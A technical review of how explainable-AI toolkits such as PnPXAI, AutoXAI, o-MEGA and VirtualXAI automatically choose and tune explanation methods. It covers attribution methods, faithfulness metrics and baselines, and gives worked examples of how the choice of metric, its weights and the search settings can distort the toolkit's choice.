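# Automatic choice of explanation methods in explainable-AI toolkits: which design choices affect reliability

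## What explainers produce and how explanations are scored

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. An explainer, its basic tool, takes a trained model and an input and returns an explanation of the output. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) counted 312 papers that introduced an explainer at twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Some software toolkits, including AutoXAI (2022), PnPXAI (2025) and o-MEGA (2025), now choose an explainer for the user. They run several on a model, score the results and present the one with the best score, so the user need not know how any of them works. Whether that result reflects the model or only looks right depends on what the explainers compute and what the scores measure.

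Most explainers return an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. In a patient's attribution, "sneeze" and "headache" have positive weights because they count towards the prediction, and "no fatigue" has a negative weight because it counts against it. For an image, software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap.

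### How the main families compute an attribution

The families mostly agree on a very simple model. For example, if f = 3a + 2b + c, all three features equal 1, and 0 represents an absent feature, then a gets a score of 3, b gets 2 and c gets 1. On neural networks, the families give different scores because each has its own way of reducing a complicated function to one number per feature.

A local surrogate is a simpler model that approximates the original model near one input. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, first divides the input into parts that can be switched on or off, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random parts switched off, runs the model on each, and weights each copy by how close it is to the original input. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as the attribution. The user must choose the number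 of copies, how fast the weights fall with distance, how many parts may get a nonzero coefficient, how to group pixels into patches, and what replaces a patch that is switched off (Ribeiro and colleagues used grey). This replacement is called the baseline, which is the value used for a feature when an explainer or a metric treats it as absent.

Kernel SHAP follows mostly the same routine but weights the copies so that the regression coefficients estimate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the features one at a time. The regression weight for a copy with d of m features at baseline is proportional to 1 / [C(m,d) · d · (m − d)], where C(m,d) is the number of ways to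 pick d features from m. With ten features, a copy with one feature at baseline gets 70 times the weight of a copy with five at baseline. Kernel SHAP does not specify the number of samples, the grouping of features or the baseline.

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this for every pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that a gradient map of a car picture shows which changes would make it more or less of a car, rather than what supports the prediction. Gradients can also miss important features. If the output rises with a feature and then levels off, the gradient on the plateau is zero even though the feature caused the rise. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a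 straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplying each feature's average by its change from the baseline. The attributions then add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. The user must choose the baseline and the number of steps. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the user must choose the amount of noise and the number of copies.

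Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer. This causes problems when contributions nearly cancel, because the method then divides by a number close to zero. One remedy adds a small constant ε to the denominator, but then the total is no longer preserved exactly. Another weights positive and negative contributions separately by α and β, which must sum to 1. Samek and colleagues ran LRP with ε at 0.01 and at 100, and with α = 2 and β = −1, and did not tune any of these values. LRP also needs a rule for every kind of layer. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) has no LRP results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, because the implementation could not handle connections that skip layers. *Always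 Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends LRP to arbitrary architectures by defining it on the elementary operations from which all layers are built.

Class activation maps are used with convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM, the usual version, takes one layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid. It averages each gradient to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The main setting left to choose is which layer to use.

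Attention-based methods apply to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer computes several attention tables, which record how much each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image) draws on every other token. Attention rollout merges the tables within each layer, then multiplies the merged tables together from the first layer to the last to score how much each input token contributes to the end result. The user must decide how to merge the tables, for instance by mean or maximum, and whether to drop weak connections. Plain rollout doesn't take the predicted class into account, so it gives the same map for every class. Later methods use gradients to make the map depend on the class.

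### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what people expect or would mark as important. The two are easy to confuse because people can check an explanation by eye only against what they already expect.

When a model has learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation of its predictions can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "church" would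 have looked sensible but hidden this defect.

An odd-looking heatmap is also not proof of a bad explainer, because the fault may lie in the model. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) describes the four combinations of a sound or faulty model with a sound or faulty explainer, and a person who judges by looks reaches the right conclusion in only one of them. Even a sound model may rely on different parts of an image than people do. In an example from Samek and colleagues, the empty space on the left of a handwritten 3 is strong evidence that the digit is a 3, because a stroke there would make it an 8, so a good heatmap highlights that space.

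So plausibility cannot stand in for faithfulness. Faithfulness, though, turns out to be several things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight published tests of it in a common notation and find three kinds. In some tests the attribution values should predict how the output changes. In others, disturbing the features marked important should move the output. In the rest, those features should be enough on their own to keep the output up. They then take three of the tests:

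- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attribution predicts for a perturbation and the change that occurs. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after deleting the selected features. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. Lower is better.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that for any two of these tests, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the tests rank in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either "great" or "superb". For a review containing both, an explanation that selects only "great" scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because deleting "great" does not change the output. Shanklin and colleagues consider neither test mistaken. "Important" can mean "enough for the output" or "needed for it",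 and an attribution alone does not show which is meant. A toolkit that optimizes one of these scores therefore chooses a meaning for the user.

### Continuity, compactness and the Co-12 list

Most toolkits also score explanations on continuity and compactness. Continuity, or stability, means that similar inputs get similar explanations. A common metric is max-sensitivity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as the most an attribution can change when the input moves within a given radius. According to OpenXAIProject's *Metrics*, PnPXAI approximates it by adding random noise to eight copies of the input and keeping the largest relative change in the attribution. Compactness means that the explanation is small enough to understand. PnPXAI measures it by sorting the attribution values into ten bins and computing the entropy of the distribution, which is low when most values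 fall in the same bin.

Neither metric measures whether the attribution fits the model. A map that gives every pixel the value 1, whatever the image, gets the best possible score on both. The metrics make sense only alongside a test of faithfulness, and how much weight to give them relative to that test is a design decision.

Both qualities belong to the Co-12, a list of twelve properties into which Nauta and colleagues grouped what researchers had asked of explanations. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues later reviewed 86 metrics in 17 toolkits to see which of the twelve those metrics measured.

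| Property | What it concerns | Metric in any of the 17 toolkits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Truth to the model (faithfulness) | Yes |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | Yes |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Yes |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Yes |
| Contrastivity | Why this output and not another | Yes |
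| Covariate complexity | Whether people can understand the features in the explanation | No |
| Compactness | Size | Yes |
| Composition | Format and organization | No |
| Confidence | Whether it comes with a measure of certainty | No |
| Context | Fit to the user's needs and expertise | No |
| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge (plausibility) | Yes |
| Controllability | Whether the user can influence it | No |

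The gaps fall mostly on the side of the person reading the explanation. A toolkit can only optimize what has a formula. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PnPXAI*, took correctness, continuity and compactness from the list, leaving out anything that needs human judgement. (They also write that their evaluator assesses the "plausibility" of explanations, when by the usual definitions the main thing it assesses is faithfulness.)

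### Deletion curves and the area between them

The usual way to score faithfulness is to remove features and measure how the model's output changes. Samek and colleagues divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, overwrote the squares with random values in order of attributed importance, and recorded the class score after each step. The score should drop sharply in the early steps if the attribution has identified what the model uses. They averaged the drop over all steps and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). LRP had a higher AOPC than gradient maps on all three of their image collections, and on one collection gradient maps scored lower than removing squares at random.

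A single curve can mislead because some small input changes badly disrupt a neural network's output without removing anything meaningful. An attribution can therefore score well by finding the places where the network is vulnerable to such changes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a test in which the curve for Integrated Gradients had by far the steepest initial fall and then levelled off, and attributes this pattern to these adversarial effects.

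*Restricting the Flow* therefore adds a second curve, made by removing the least important features first, which should stay high for as long as possible. The score is the area between the two curves, now often called the area between perturbation curves (ABPC). A random ordering gives the same curve in both directions on average, so it scores zero. On ResNet-50 with 8×8-pixel tiles, *Restricting the Flow* reports 0.002 for raw gradients, 0.401 for Integrated Gradients and 0.536 for Grad-CAM. The paper's own explainer scored 0.573, but its settings came from a search that maximized this score, while the other methods used their inventors' suggested settings.

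ABPC also goes by other names. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under an insertion curve, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first. Restoring the most important pixels first is the reverse of removing the least important first, so the result would equal ABPC if both curves used the same baseline. PnPXAI uses ABPC as its default objective, the score its optimizer maximizes. Kim and colleagues credit ABPC to a paper on demographic parity, a fairness criterion, but PnPXAI's code computes the gap between perturbation curves.

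The toy model from above, f = 3a + 2b + c, outputs 6 at the input (1,1,1), and the attribution ranks its features in the order a, b, c. The baseline is (0,0,0), so removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing the features one at a time in ranked order lowers the output to 3, then 1, then 0, while removing them in the opposite order lowers it to 5, then 3, then 0.

Now let the baseline be (1,0,0). Removing b or c still sets it to 0, but removing a leaves it at 1.

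| Features removed | Baseline (0,0,0), a first | Baseline (0,0,0), c first | Baseline (1,0,0), a first | Baseline (1,0,0), c first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Two | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Area under curve | 7 | 11 | 14.5 | 12.5 |

To get the areas, join the points with straight lines and add up the strips. For the first column that is (6+3)/2 + (3+1)/2 + (1+0)/2 = 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7, and for the second it is 5.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 11. ABPC is 11 − 7 = 4. With the other baseline the strips are 6 + 5 + 3.5 = 14.5 and 5.5 + 4 + 3 = 12.5, so ABPC is 12.5 − 14.5 = −2. The model, the input and the attribution have not changed, and the score has gone from good to worse than random. (Software often reports the average gap per step, the form given in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*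 (2026). That makes the two scores 1.33 and −0.67.)

Infidelity would not have revealed this, because for a linear model the attribution (3, 2, 1) predicts the effect of every perturbation exactly, so its infidelity is zero with either baseline.

### What a baseline means

The baseline (1,0,0) may be the right one. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, for telling rejected loan applicants why they were rejected. Its baseline is the profile of an approved applicant. If the rejected applicant has the same income as the approved one, income gets no share of the blame, however much weight the model gives it, because it does not distinguish the two. The baseline determines what the input is compared with. The attribution 3, 2, 1 is correct when the baseline is all zeros. With baseline (1,0,0), the Shapley values are 0, 2 and 1, which gives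 the order b, c, a. That order scores 4 with baseline (1,0,0) and −2 with all zeros, the reverse of the first result.

So an explainer does well when the metric uses the same baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models. If the metric replaces removed features with zero, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and two methods that mask parts of the image get the best deletion scores. If it adds uniform noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best. This is because zeroing a feature changes the output by the weight times the feature's value, while the expected effect of the noise depends only on the weight. They also found that changing the baseline altered the deletion rankings of explainers on real image networks.

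The choice is harder for images than for loans because no pixel value means "nothing here". Toolkits and papers use black, grey, the average colour, a blur or random noise. Each produces pictures unlike anything the network saw in training, so a falling score may reflect the strangeness of the picture as well as the loss of information. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations* deliberately matches the metric to the explainer, and states that its scores validate attributions "under the exact perturbation operator used to generate the explanations". This is a fair test of whether the explainer computed the attributions correctly, but it cannot show whether the operator was a sensible stand-in for absence. For this reason, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a metric should not share the assumptions of the explainers it scores.

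### Why automate the choice

Rawal and colleagues also show that explainers can disagree about the same prediction. They trained a neural network to predict diabetes and explained one positive prediction with four explainers. The patient's glucose counted towards the diagnosis under both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but body mass index counted against it under SHAP and towards it under Integrated Gradients. Nobody can check which is right, because that would require a full account of how the network reached its output, and people use explainers because they don't have one.

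The number of candidate explanations makes evaluation harder. PnPXAI offered fourteen explainers for a single classifier of liver scans. If each had three settings with five possible values apiece, there would be 1,750 explanations of every scan. Nauta and colleagues cite the observation that small parameter changes can produce thousands of explanations, far faster than anyone can run studies with people. They also found that a third of the papers introducing an explainer supported it only with hand-picked examples. A program can compute a score such as ABPC for every candidate and keep the one that scores highest, without known correct explanations or expert review.

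## How a toolkit detects, recommends, scores and tunes

Most explanation software leaves the choice of method to the user. Captum, OmniXAI and OpenXAI, which Kim and colleagues compare with PnPXAI, supply explainers, and the user decides which to run and with what settings. (OpenXAI is separate from OpenXAIProject, the group that publishes PnPXAI.) Users of Quantus, a library of metrics, also choose which metrics to run. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists six categories, and the faithfulness category contains twelve metrics.

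Evaluating explanations by hand at least shows the user the assumptions behind a score. To compute infidelity in Captum, the user supplies the function that perturbs the input. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that a metric may not measure what its inventors intended, and that its settings "may (and should) change" with the task and the data. An automatic toolkit has to make all of these choices for the user.

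PnPXAI uses four modules. A detector identifies the model's structure, a recommender lists the explainers that work with it, an evaluator scores explanations, and an optimizer searches for better settings. KAIST, the South Korean university behind the toolkit, advertises that it works "without requiring expert knowledge". The documentation's examples use ResNet-18, a small image classifier that is convenient for illustrating how the modules work.

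### The detector

OpenXAIProject's *Detector* describes a detector that collects a PyTorch model's registered layers and makes a symbolic trace of the model. To make the trace, the software runs the model's code with a placeholder instead of a real image and records each operation in a graph. PyTorch's *torch.fx* lists code analysis as one use of such a trace. For ResNet-18, the detector outputs a set of layer types, mainly convolution, batch normalization, pooling and linear layers.

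The structure matters most for LRP, with its separate rule for each kind of layer. For a linear layer, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is its weight to neuron j and R is relevance, the rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ·wₖⱼ ] · Rⱼ

A max-pooling layer has no weights, so the formula does not apply, and implementations usually give all the relevance to the largest input. ResNet-18 also has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, and LRP needs a rule for this addition too. If the two values being added are 3 and 1 and their sum has relevance 8, the natural split is 6 and 2. The addition is only a plus sign in the code, so it appears in the trace but not in the list of layers. Attention layers are harder because they multiply two computed quantities, and a product has no obvious split, since it is zero if either factor is.

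Integrated Gradients needs none of these rules because PyTorch can automatically differentiate any chain of its standard operations, whichever layers the chain contains.

The trace leaves out control flow that depends on the input, and functions from outside PyTorch. For example, a text model might send long documents through an extra layer, but the placeholder has no length to determine which branch the trace should follow. Another model might call NumPy, a general numerical library, partway through its computation. OpenXAIProject asks users to rewrite such code so that the later modules work properly, which is demanding for people who chose the toolkit to avoid technical details.

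Even a complete trace doesn't show what the model has learned. The documentation's example loads ResNet-18 without trained weights, so its classifications are meaningless, but the detector returns the same set of layers as it would for a trained one. The other modules could then recommend, score and tune explanations of the untrained model.

### The recommender

The user states the data type. OpenXAIProject's *Auto Explanation*, for instance, describes a ready-made class for image classification, which fixes the type as images. The recommender then looks up the data type and the detected architecture in a mapping table and keeps the explainers that match both. OpenXAIProject's *Recommender* gives the current version, which has fourteen explainers:

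| Explainers | Data types | Architectures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Images, text, structured data, time series | Linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer, decision trees |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP, RAP | Images, text, time series | Linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
| FullGrad | Images | Linear, convolutional, recurrent, transformer |
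| Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM | Images, time series | Convolutional |
| AttentionRollout, TransformerAttribution | Images, text | Transformer |

Several of these are variants of explainers in the previous section. VarGrad is SmoothGrad with the variance in place of the mean. RAP propagates relevance backwards, as LRP does. FullGrad adds the gradients of the network's bias terms to those of the input. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map.

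ResNet-18 with images qualifies for twelve of the fourteen methods, all except the two for transformers. The user may see a longer list because the package contains several versions of LRP with different rules.

The table shows whether an explainer can run on a model. In the documented example, the recommender takes only the data type and the model as arguments, so users cannot specify a goal, although Kim and colleagues write in the package's description that it works from "the user's preferences and goals". A radiologist who wants to know why the model found a tumour gets the same list as an engineer who suspects that the model uses the markings on the scan. Someone who wants to know what would have to change for a different result gets a list of attribution methods, none of which shows this.

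The table and the paper differ even on the narrower question. The table allows only LIME and Kernel SHAP for structured data, meaning data in rows and columns. In one of the paper's case studies, however, Kim and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients and LRP to a model that predicts acute kidney injury from 79 features of hospital data. This is mathematically possible because a neural network has gradients whether its inputs are pixels or blood tests. A plausible reason for the stricter rule is that tables often contain categories, such as blood group, and the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input would pass through values halfway between two groups. But not every column contains categories, and a user who followed the current recommender for the kidney model would never see either method. The table also limits FullGrad to images, a restriction the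 paper does not make.

These omissions affect which explainer the toolkit chooses as much as any metric does. If the most faithful explainer for a model is missing from the list, the toolkit cannot choose it, however well it scores and tunes the others.

### The evaluator

For images, OpenXAIProject has four default metrics: MuFidelity and ABPC for correctness, Sensitivity for continuity, and Complexity for compactness. Its *Evaluator* also lists completeness as a property of interest but has no metric for it yet.

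MuFidelity tests whether attribution values predict how the output changes. In the code published by OpenXAIProject, it makes 150 copies of the image, adds noise to each, and divides each into a 9 by 9 grid. It then sets 17 random cells in each copy to a baseline value, zero by default, records how far the class score falls, and adds up the attribution in those cells. The metric is the rank correlation between the 150 falls and the 150 sums, so it is 1 if larger sums always go with larger falls. The noise scale controls both the strength of the noise and the number of cells removed, so reducing the noise also removes a smaller part of the image.

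Settings like these are hard to choose without knowing the data. By default, Sensitivity adds random noise between −0.2 and 0.2 to every feature. This noise disturbs a normalized image moderately. In a patient's record with raw units, it would barely change a platelet count but could greatly change blood creatinine, a standard measure of kidney function. The evaluator has no information about which changes a doctor would consider small.

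Two of the default metrics also assume image-shaped input. MuFidelity's grid has no meaning for a row of 79 columns, and the published code for Complexity rejects attributions that are plain lists of numbers. A user with structured data would have to adapt both metrics.

For text, the default metrics are ABPC and the two curves it is computed from, which the package calls MoRF (most relevant features first) and LeRF (least relevant first). All three come from a single deletion test, so an explainer that ranks first on all of them has done well on only one kind of test. None of them measures continuity or compactness.

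The documentation repeats the paper's reference for ABPC, *Retiring ΔDP* by Han and colleagues (2023), whose subtitle concerns demographic parity. This is probably a mistake, since *Restricting the Flow* matches what the code computes much better. The citation doesn't affect the scores, but a user who follows it is unlikely to learn why ABPC should measure faithfulness.

### The optimizer

In the paper, Kim and colleagues describe a grid search, which tries every combination of the listed values, with ABPC as the default objective. OpenXAIProject's current package also offers random search and a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), and uses TPE by default. Its optimizing function has no default objective, so the caller must name a metric.

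TPE chooses new settings based on those it has already tried. It splits them into a group with good scores and a group with the rest, estimates how common each value is in each group, and next tries values that are much more common in the good group. This saves time because the search doesn't have to try every combination. An explainer with three settings of five values each has 125 combinations, while the example that Kim and colleagues give for the package runs 50 trials by default. Their later experiment code uses 100 trials for most of its searches with ABPC. The search may therefore miss a good combination. It also involves chance, and the package does not fix the random seed by default, so two runs on the same model and image can end with different settings.

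The search maximizes its objective by default, which suits ABPC and MuFidelity, but lower values are better for Sensitivity and Complexity. Going by the documentation, a user who chose Sensitivity as the objective without changing the direction would get the least stable explanation the search could find. The package's example is confusing because it has the comment "less is better" next to the instruction to maximize.

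According to OpenXAIProject's *Optimizer*, each trial changes the explainer and also picks settings for a postprocessor, which normalizes or otherwise transforms the attribution before the metric scores it. Multiplying all values by the same positive factor preserves their order and therefore ABPC, but other transformations can change both. Take f = 3a − 2b + c at the input (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros. The contributions are 3, −2 and 1, which gives the order a, c, b and an ABPC of 10. If the postprocessor takes absolute values, the order becomes a, b, c and ABPC drops to 4, although the explainer's output is the same. An optimizer may therefore rank one explainer above another because of how the package transformed their attributions.

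When a setting is itself a function, the search can pick the function and then tune it. This is a particular concern when the setting is an explainer's baseline. As the previous section showed, an attribution scores well when the explainer and the metric use the same baseline, so a search that maximizes ABPC will tend to move the explainer's baseline towards the metric's, whether or not that baseline is a sensible way to represent missing features.

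The function can tune on one input or several, and the package's example tunes on sixteen images at once. If a user tunes separately for each image, two heatmaps may differ because of their settings rather than because the model treated the images differently. The function has no named argument for a held-out check, which would test the chosen settings on inputs or metrics not used in the search. The winning settings are scored on the same data and metric used to select them, so the score probably overstates their quality somewhat.

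### AutoXAI's question and weights

AutoXAI, the earliest of the three toolkits, asks the user for more information at the start. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a physician who uses a neural network to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. The physician chooses a question from a prepared list ("Why this prediction?") and a type of answer (the influence of each feature). AutoXAI then keeps the explainers and metrics tagged for that pair. In this example, the explainers are LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the metrics are robustness (for continuity), infidelity (for correctness) and the number of features (for compactness).

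In AutoXAI's other example, a security manager wants to know what the messages that a spam filter misclassifies look like. The chosen type of answer is a set of typical messages, so AutoXAI offers three algorithms that select representative examples. The user's question therefore changes the candidates, which PnPXAI's recommender does not allow. The question can also remove faithfulness from the objective. Here the metrics measure how well the selected messages cover the data, how varied they are and how many there are. The filter's predictions are used only beforehand, to separate the misclassified messages from the rest.

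The user then gives each property a weight. The default is 1, and 0 means that AutoXAI ignores the property. For explainer f with settings h, the optimizer maximizes

A(f, h) = (1/c) · Σ w_q · s_q( m_q(f, h) )

where the sum runs over the c chosen properties, m_q is the metric for property q, w_q is its weight and s_q rescales the metric so that no metric dominates because of its units. (Dividing by c and not by the sum of the weights means that A is not a true weighted mean, but the order of the candidates is the same.)

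In the diabetes example the weights are 1 for robustness, 2 for infidelity and 0.5 for the number of features. The top result in the published ranking is LIME with one feature, with rescaled scores of 0.727, 0.833 and 1.351. Its total is (1 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023. LIME with three features is only just behind at 1.019. Applying the formula to the published scores with other weights on the number of features gives a different winner each time:

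| Features in LIME's explanation | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | **1.023** | 0.933 | 0.843 |
| Three | 1.019 | **0.970** | 0.920 |
| Five | 0.963 | 0.953 | **0.944** |

A one-feature explanation no longer scores best once the weight on brevity falls below about 0.48. Few physicians could say whether brevity matters to them 0.5 or 0.45 times as much as stability. Cugny and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want the physician to see explanations of several sizes before choosing one.

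AutoXAI bases the rescaling s_q on scores it has already computed, starting with those of the explainers at their default settings. A high total therefore means that a candidate did well compared with the other candidates. If all of them misrepresent the model, one still ranks first, and its total may be as high as if it represented the model accurately.

Cugny and colleagues search the settings with Bayesian optimization. This method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, and uses it to choose what to try next. The diabetes search runs for 25 rounds. Because some metrics are slow to calculate, AutoXAI can stop calculating a metric once its value settles, and it can reuse intermediate results. For infidelity, it generates the perturbed inputs once and reuses them in later rounds. This makes comparisons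 between rounds fairer, but the search can then fit the settings to those particular perturbations.

AutoXAI's version of infidelity perturbs the input with noise, which favours slopes over Shapley values, much as noise favoured plain gradients in the deletion tests that Picard and colleagues analysed. For f = 3a + 2b + c at the input (2,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 6, 2 and 1, because a contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the output. If noise raises a by 0.1, the output rises by 0.3, but multiplying the noise by a's Shapley value gives 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Multiplying it by a's slope gives exactly 0.3. LIME returns slopes when it fits its line to the raw feature values, so it can beat Kernel SHAP on this metric even where both are correct. Cugny and colleagues suggest that SHAP's lower fidelity on the diabetes data may come from how the model uses relationships between features,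 but the form of the metric could also be a cause.

### o-MEGA's weight for plausibility

*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. Its models match social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A model turns the post and the claim into vectors and measures their cosine similarity, and an explanation shows which words produced the match. The eleven explainers, most of them from Captum, include LIME, Kernel SHAP, several gradient methods and occlusion, which hides a few tokens at a time and measures the change.

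o-MEGA uses Optuna, a general optimization library, to search over explainers and their settings together. Its objective covers faithfulness, measured by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility, measured by comparing the attribution with words that people marked as the reason for the match. Five annotators marked the words, and Kriš and colleagues discarded every pair without a majority verdict, which left 512 pairs. The user sets a weight for each part, and the published example gives 0.5 to both. Alternatively, Optuna can treat the two as separate objectives and look for good compromises between them.

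Including plausibility in the score favors explanations that look right to people. Suppose a matching model relies on a shortcut, such as a shared hashtag, while annotators marked the words of the actual claim. With equal weights, a faithful attribution might score 0.95 on faithfulness and 0.10 on plausibility, for a total of 0.525. An attribution that highlights the claim might score 0.60 and 0.70, for a total of 0.65. The toolkit would choose the second, and the user would not learn about the shortcut. Kriš and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals often conflict and recommend a balance. A balance is reasonable for producing explanations that fact-checkers can easily follow, but it is the wrong objective for finding out whether the model can be trusted.

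The size of the search is another design choice. The published configuration allows 14 trials, and the first four initialize the search. With all eleven explainers included, each gets little more than one trial on average, so an explainer may lose because the search tried it once with poor settings. The ranges of settings are also narrow. The example configuration lets LIME use only 80 or 90 samples, while the LIME results in AutoXAI's published rankings used between about 3,700 and 8,800. Kriš and colleagues are right that a full grid quickly becomes impossible (five settings with ten values each need 100,000 evaluations), but the smaller search saves computation by restricting what the toolkit can find.

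### VirtualXAI's similar datasets

Unlike PnPXAI, AutoXAI and o-MEGA, *VirtualXAI* (Makridis, Koukos and colleagues, 2025) makes its recommendation without running explainers on the user's model. The researchers first built a repository of benchmark results. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on each of a range of public tabular datasets. They then explained each model with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles a column and measures how much the model's accuracy falls) and partial dependence (which plots the average prediction as a single feature varies). For each dataset, the repository holds scores for fidelity, simplicity, stability and accuracy.

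It also holds ratings of how understandable the explanations are, given by virtual personas rather than people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote 1,000 fictional life stories, and the researchers selected 100 of them as the basis for the personas, which then filled in a questionnaire. Methods that are common in a given field, such as healthcare or finance, receive a bonus based on literature surveys.

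When a user uploads a dataset, the system calculates characteristics such as the number of features, the share of numeric columns and the share of missing values. It uses cosine similarity to find the most similar datasets in the repository, averages their results, and recommends both a type of model and an explainer. The process is fast, and a user can run it before training anything.

However, an explanation's faithfulness depends on the model it explains, and the toolkit doesn't use the user's model when recommending a method. Two people with the same dataset get the same recommendation even if one has a linear model and the other has a neural network that has learned a shortcut. The toolkit also gives popular methods a bonus, although popularity is unrelated to faithfulness.

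Similarity between datasets is also a weak guide. One dataset might have 10 features, 80% of them numeric, and no missing values, while another has 100 features, 10% of them numeric, and 30% of its values missing. Their cosine similarity on these three numbers is 0.997, because the number of features is so much larger than the two proportions. Putting the characteristics on a common scale would fix this, but models trained on datasets with matching statistics can still use their features quite differently.

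### Routing a question to a technique

VirtualXAI uses the data to choose a method, and PnPXAI uses the model. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that the choice should start from what the user wants to know. They treat a model as a function M from inputs X to outputs Y and write E for the set of available explanation techniques. A user's uncertainty is ω = (x, y, φ), where x is the input, y is the output and φ is the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to close it. E*(ω) is the subset of E that can close this gap.

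The user puts the uncertainty into words as a query q. An ordinary interface does not accept q and offers a menu of techniques, so the user has to turn the query into a choice ê. The selection problem occurs when

ê ∉ E*(ω)

that is, when the technique the user chose is not one that would resolve the uncertainty. For example, someone who wants to reverse a decision needs to know which small changes would do it, while someone who wants to learn about the subject may need a description of the model's overall behaviour. A heatmap may help neither of them, however accurate it is.

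Vlases and Morrison propose using a language model for the translation. Their example is a medical imaging tool with four explanation techniques, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the user's question and calls the matching technique. AutoXAI's prepared list of questions serves a similar purpose but is more rigid. The main benefit of a language model is that users can ask in their own words and answer follow-up questions.

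A router needs the follow-up questions because it cannot work from the query alone. Two rejected loan applicants may both ask "Why was I turned down?", one because they want to reapply and the other because they suspect discrimination. If no technique serves both, any rule that maps the same words to the same technique will fail one of them. Vlases and Morrison accept that users may ask the same question for different reasons, and suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal before picking a technique.

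Their argument also depends on the premise that users cannot reliably match questions to techniques themselves. Their evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have found it necessary to compile a bank of typical questions, and others have catalogued cases where an explanation did not fit what the user expected. Vlases and Morrison call for studies of how unreliable users' choices are. As a next step, they suggest comparing the router with an interface that simply offers the techniques, but they report no such test.

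A router of this kind would still need an evaluator. Whether a technique belongs to E*(ω) depends on the question it can answer, so a heatmap may be the right kind of explanation and still misrepresent the model. PnPXAI scores heatmaps in detail but does not check whether the user needs one.

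## What the toolkit authors' own tests found

The PnPXAI, AutoXAI and o-MEGA papers each test their toolkit on a few example problems. For PnPXAI, Kim and colleagues compared the tuned explanations with medical knowledge that the optimizer had not used. The AutoXAI and o-MEGA tests rely on the toolkits' own metrics, and both papers report enough of the scores for a reader to work out what would have won if the metrics had been weighted differently.

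### Liver tumours and segmentation masks

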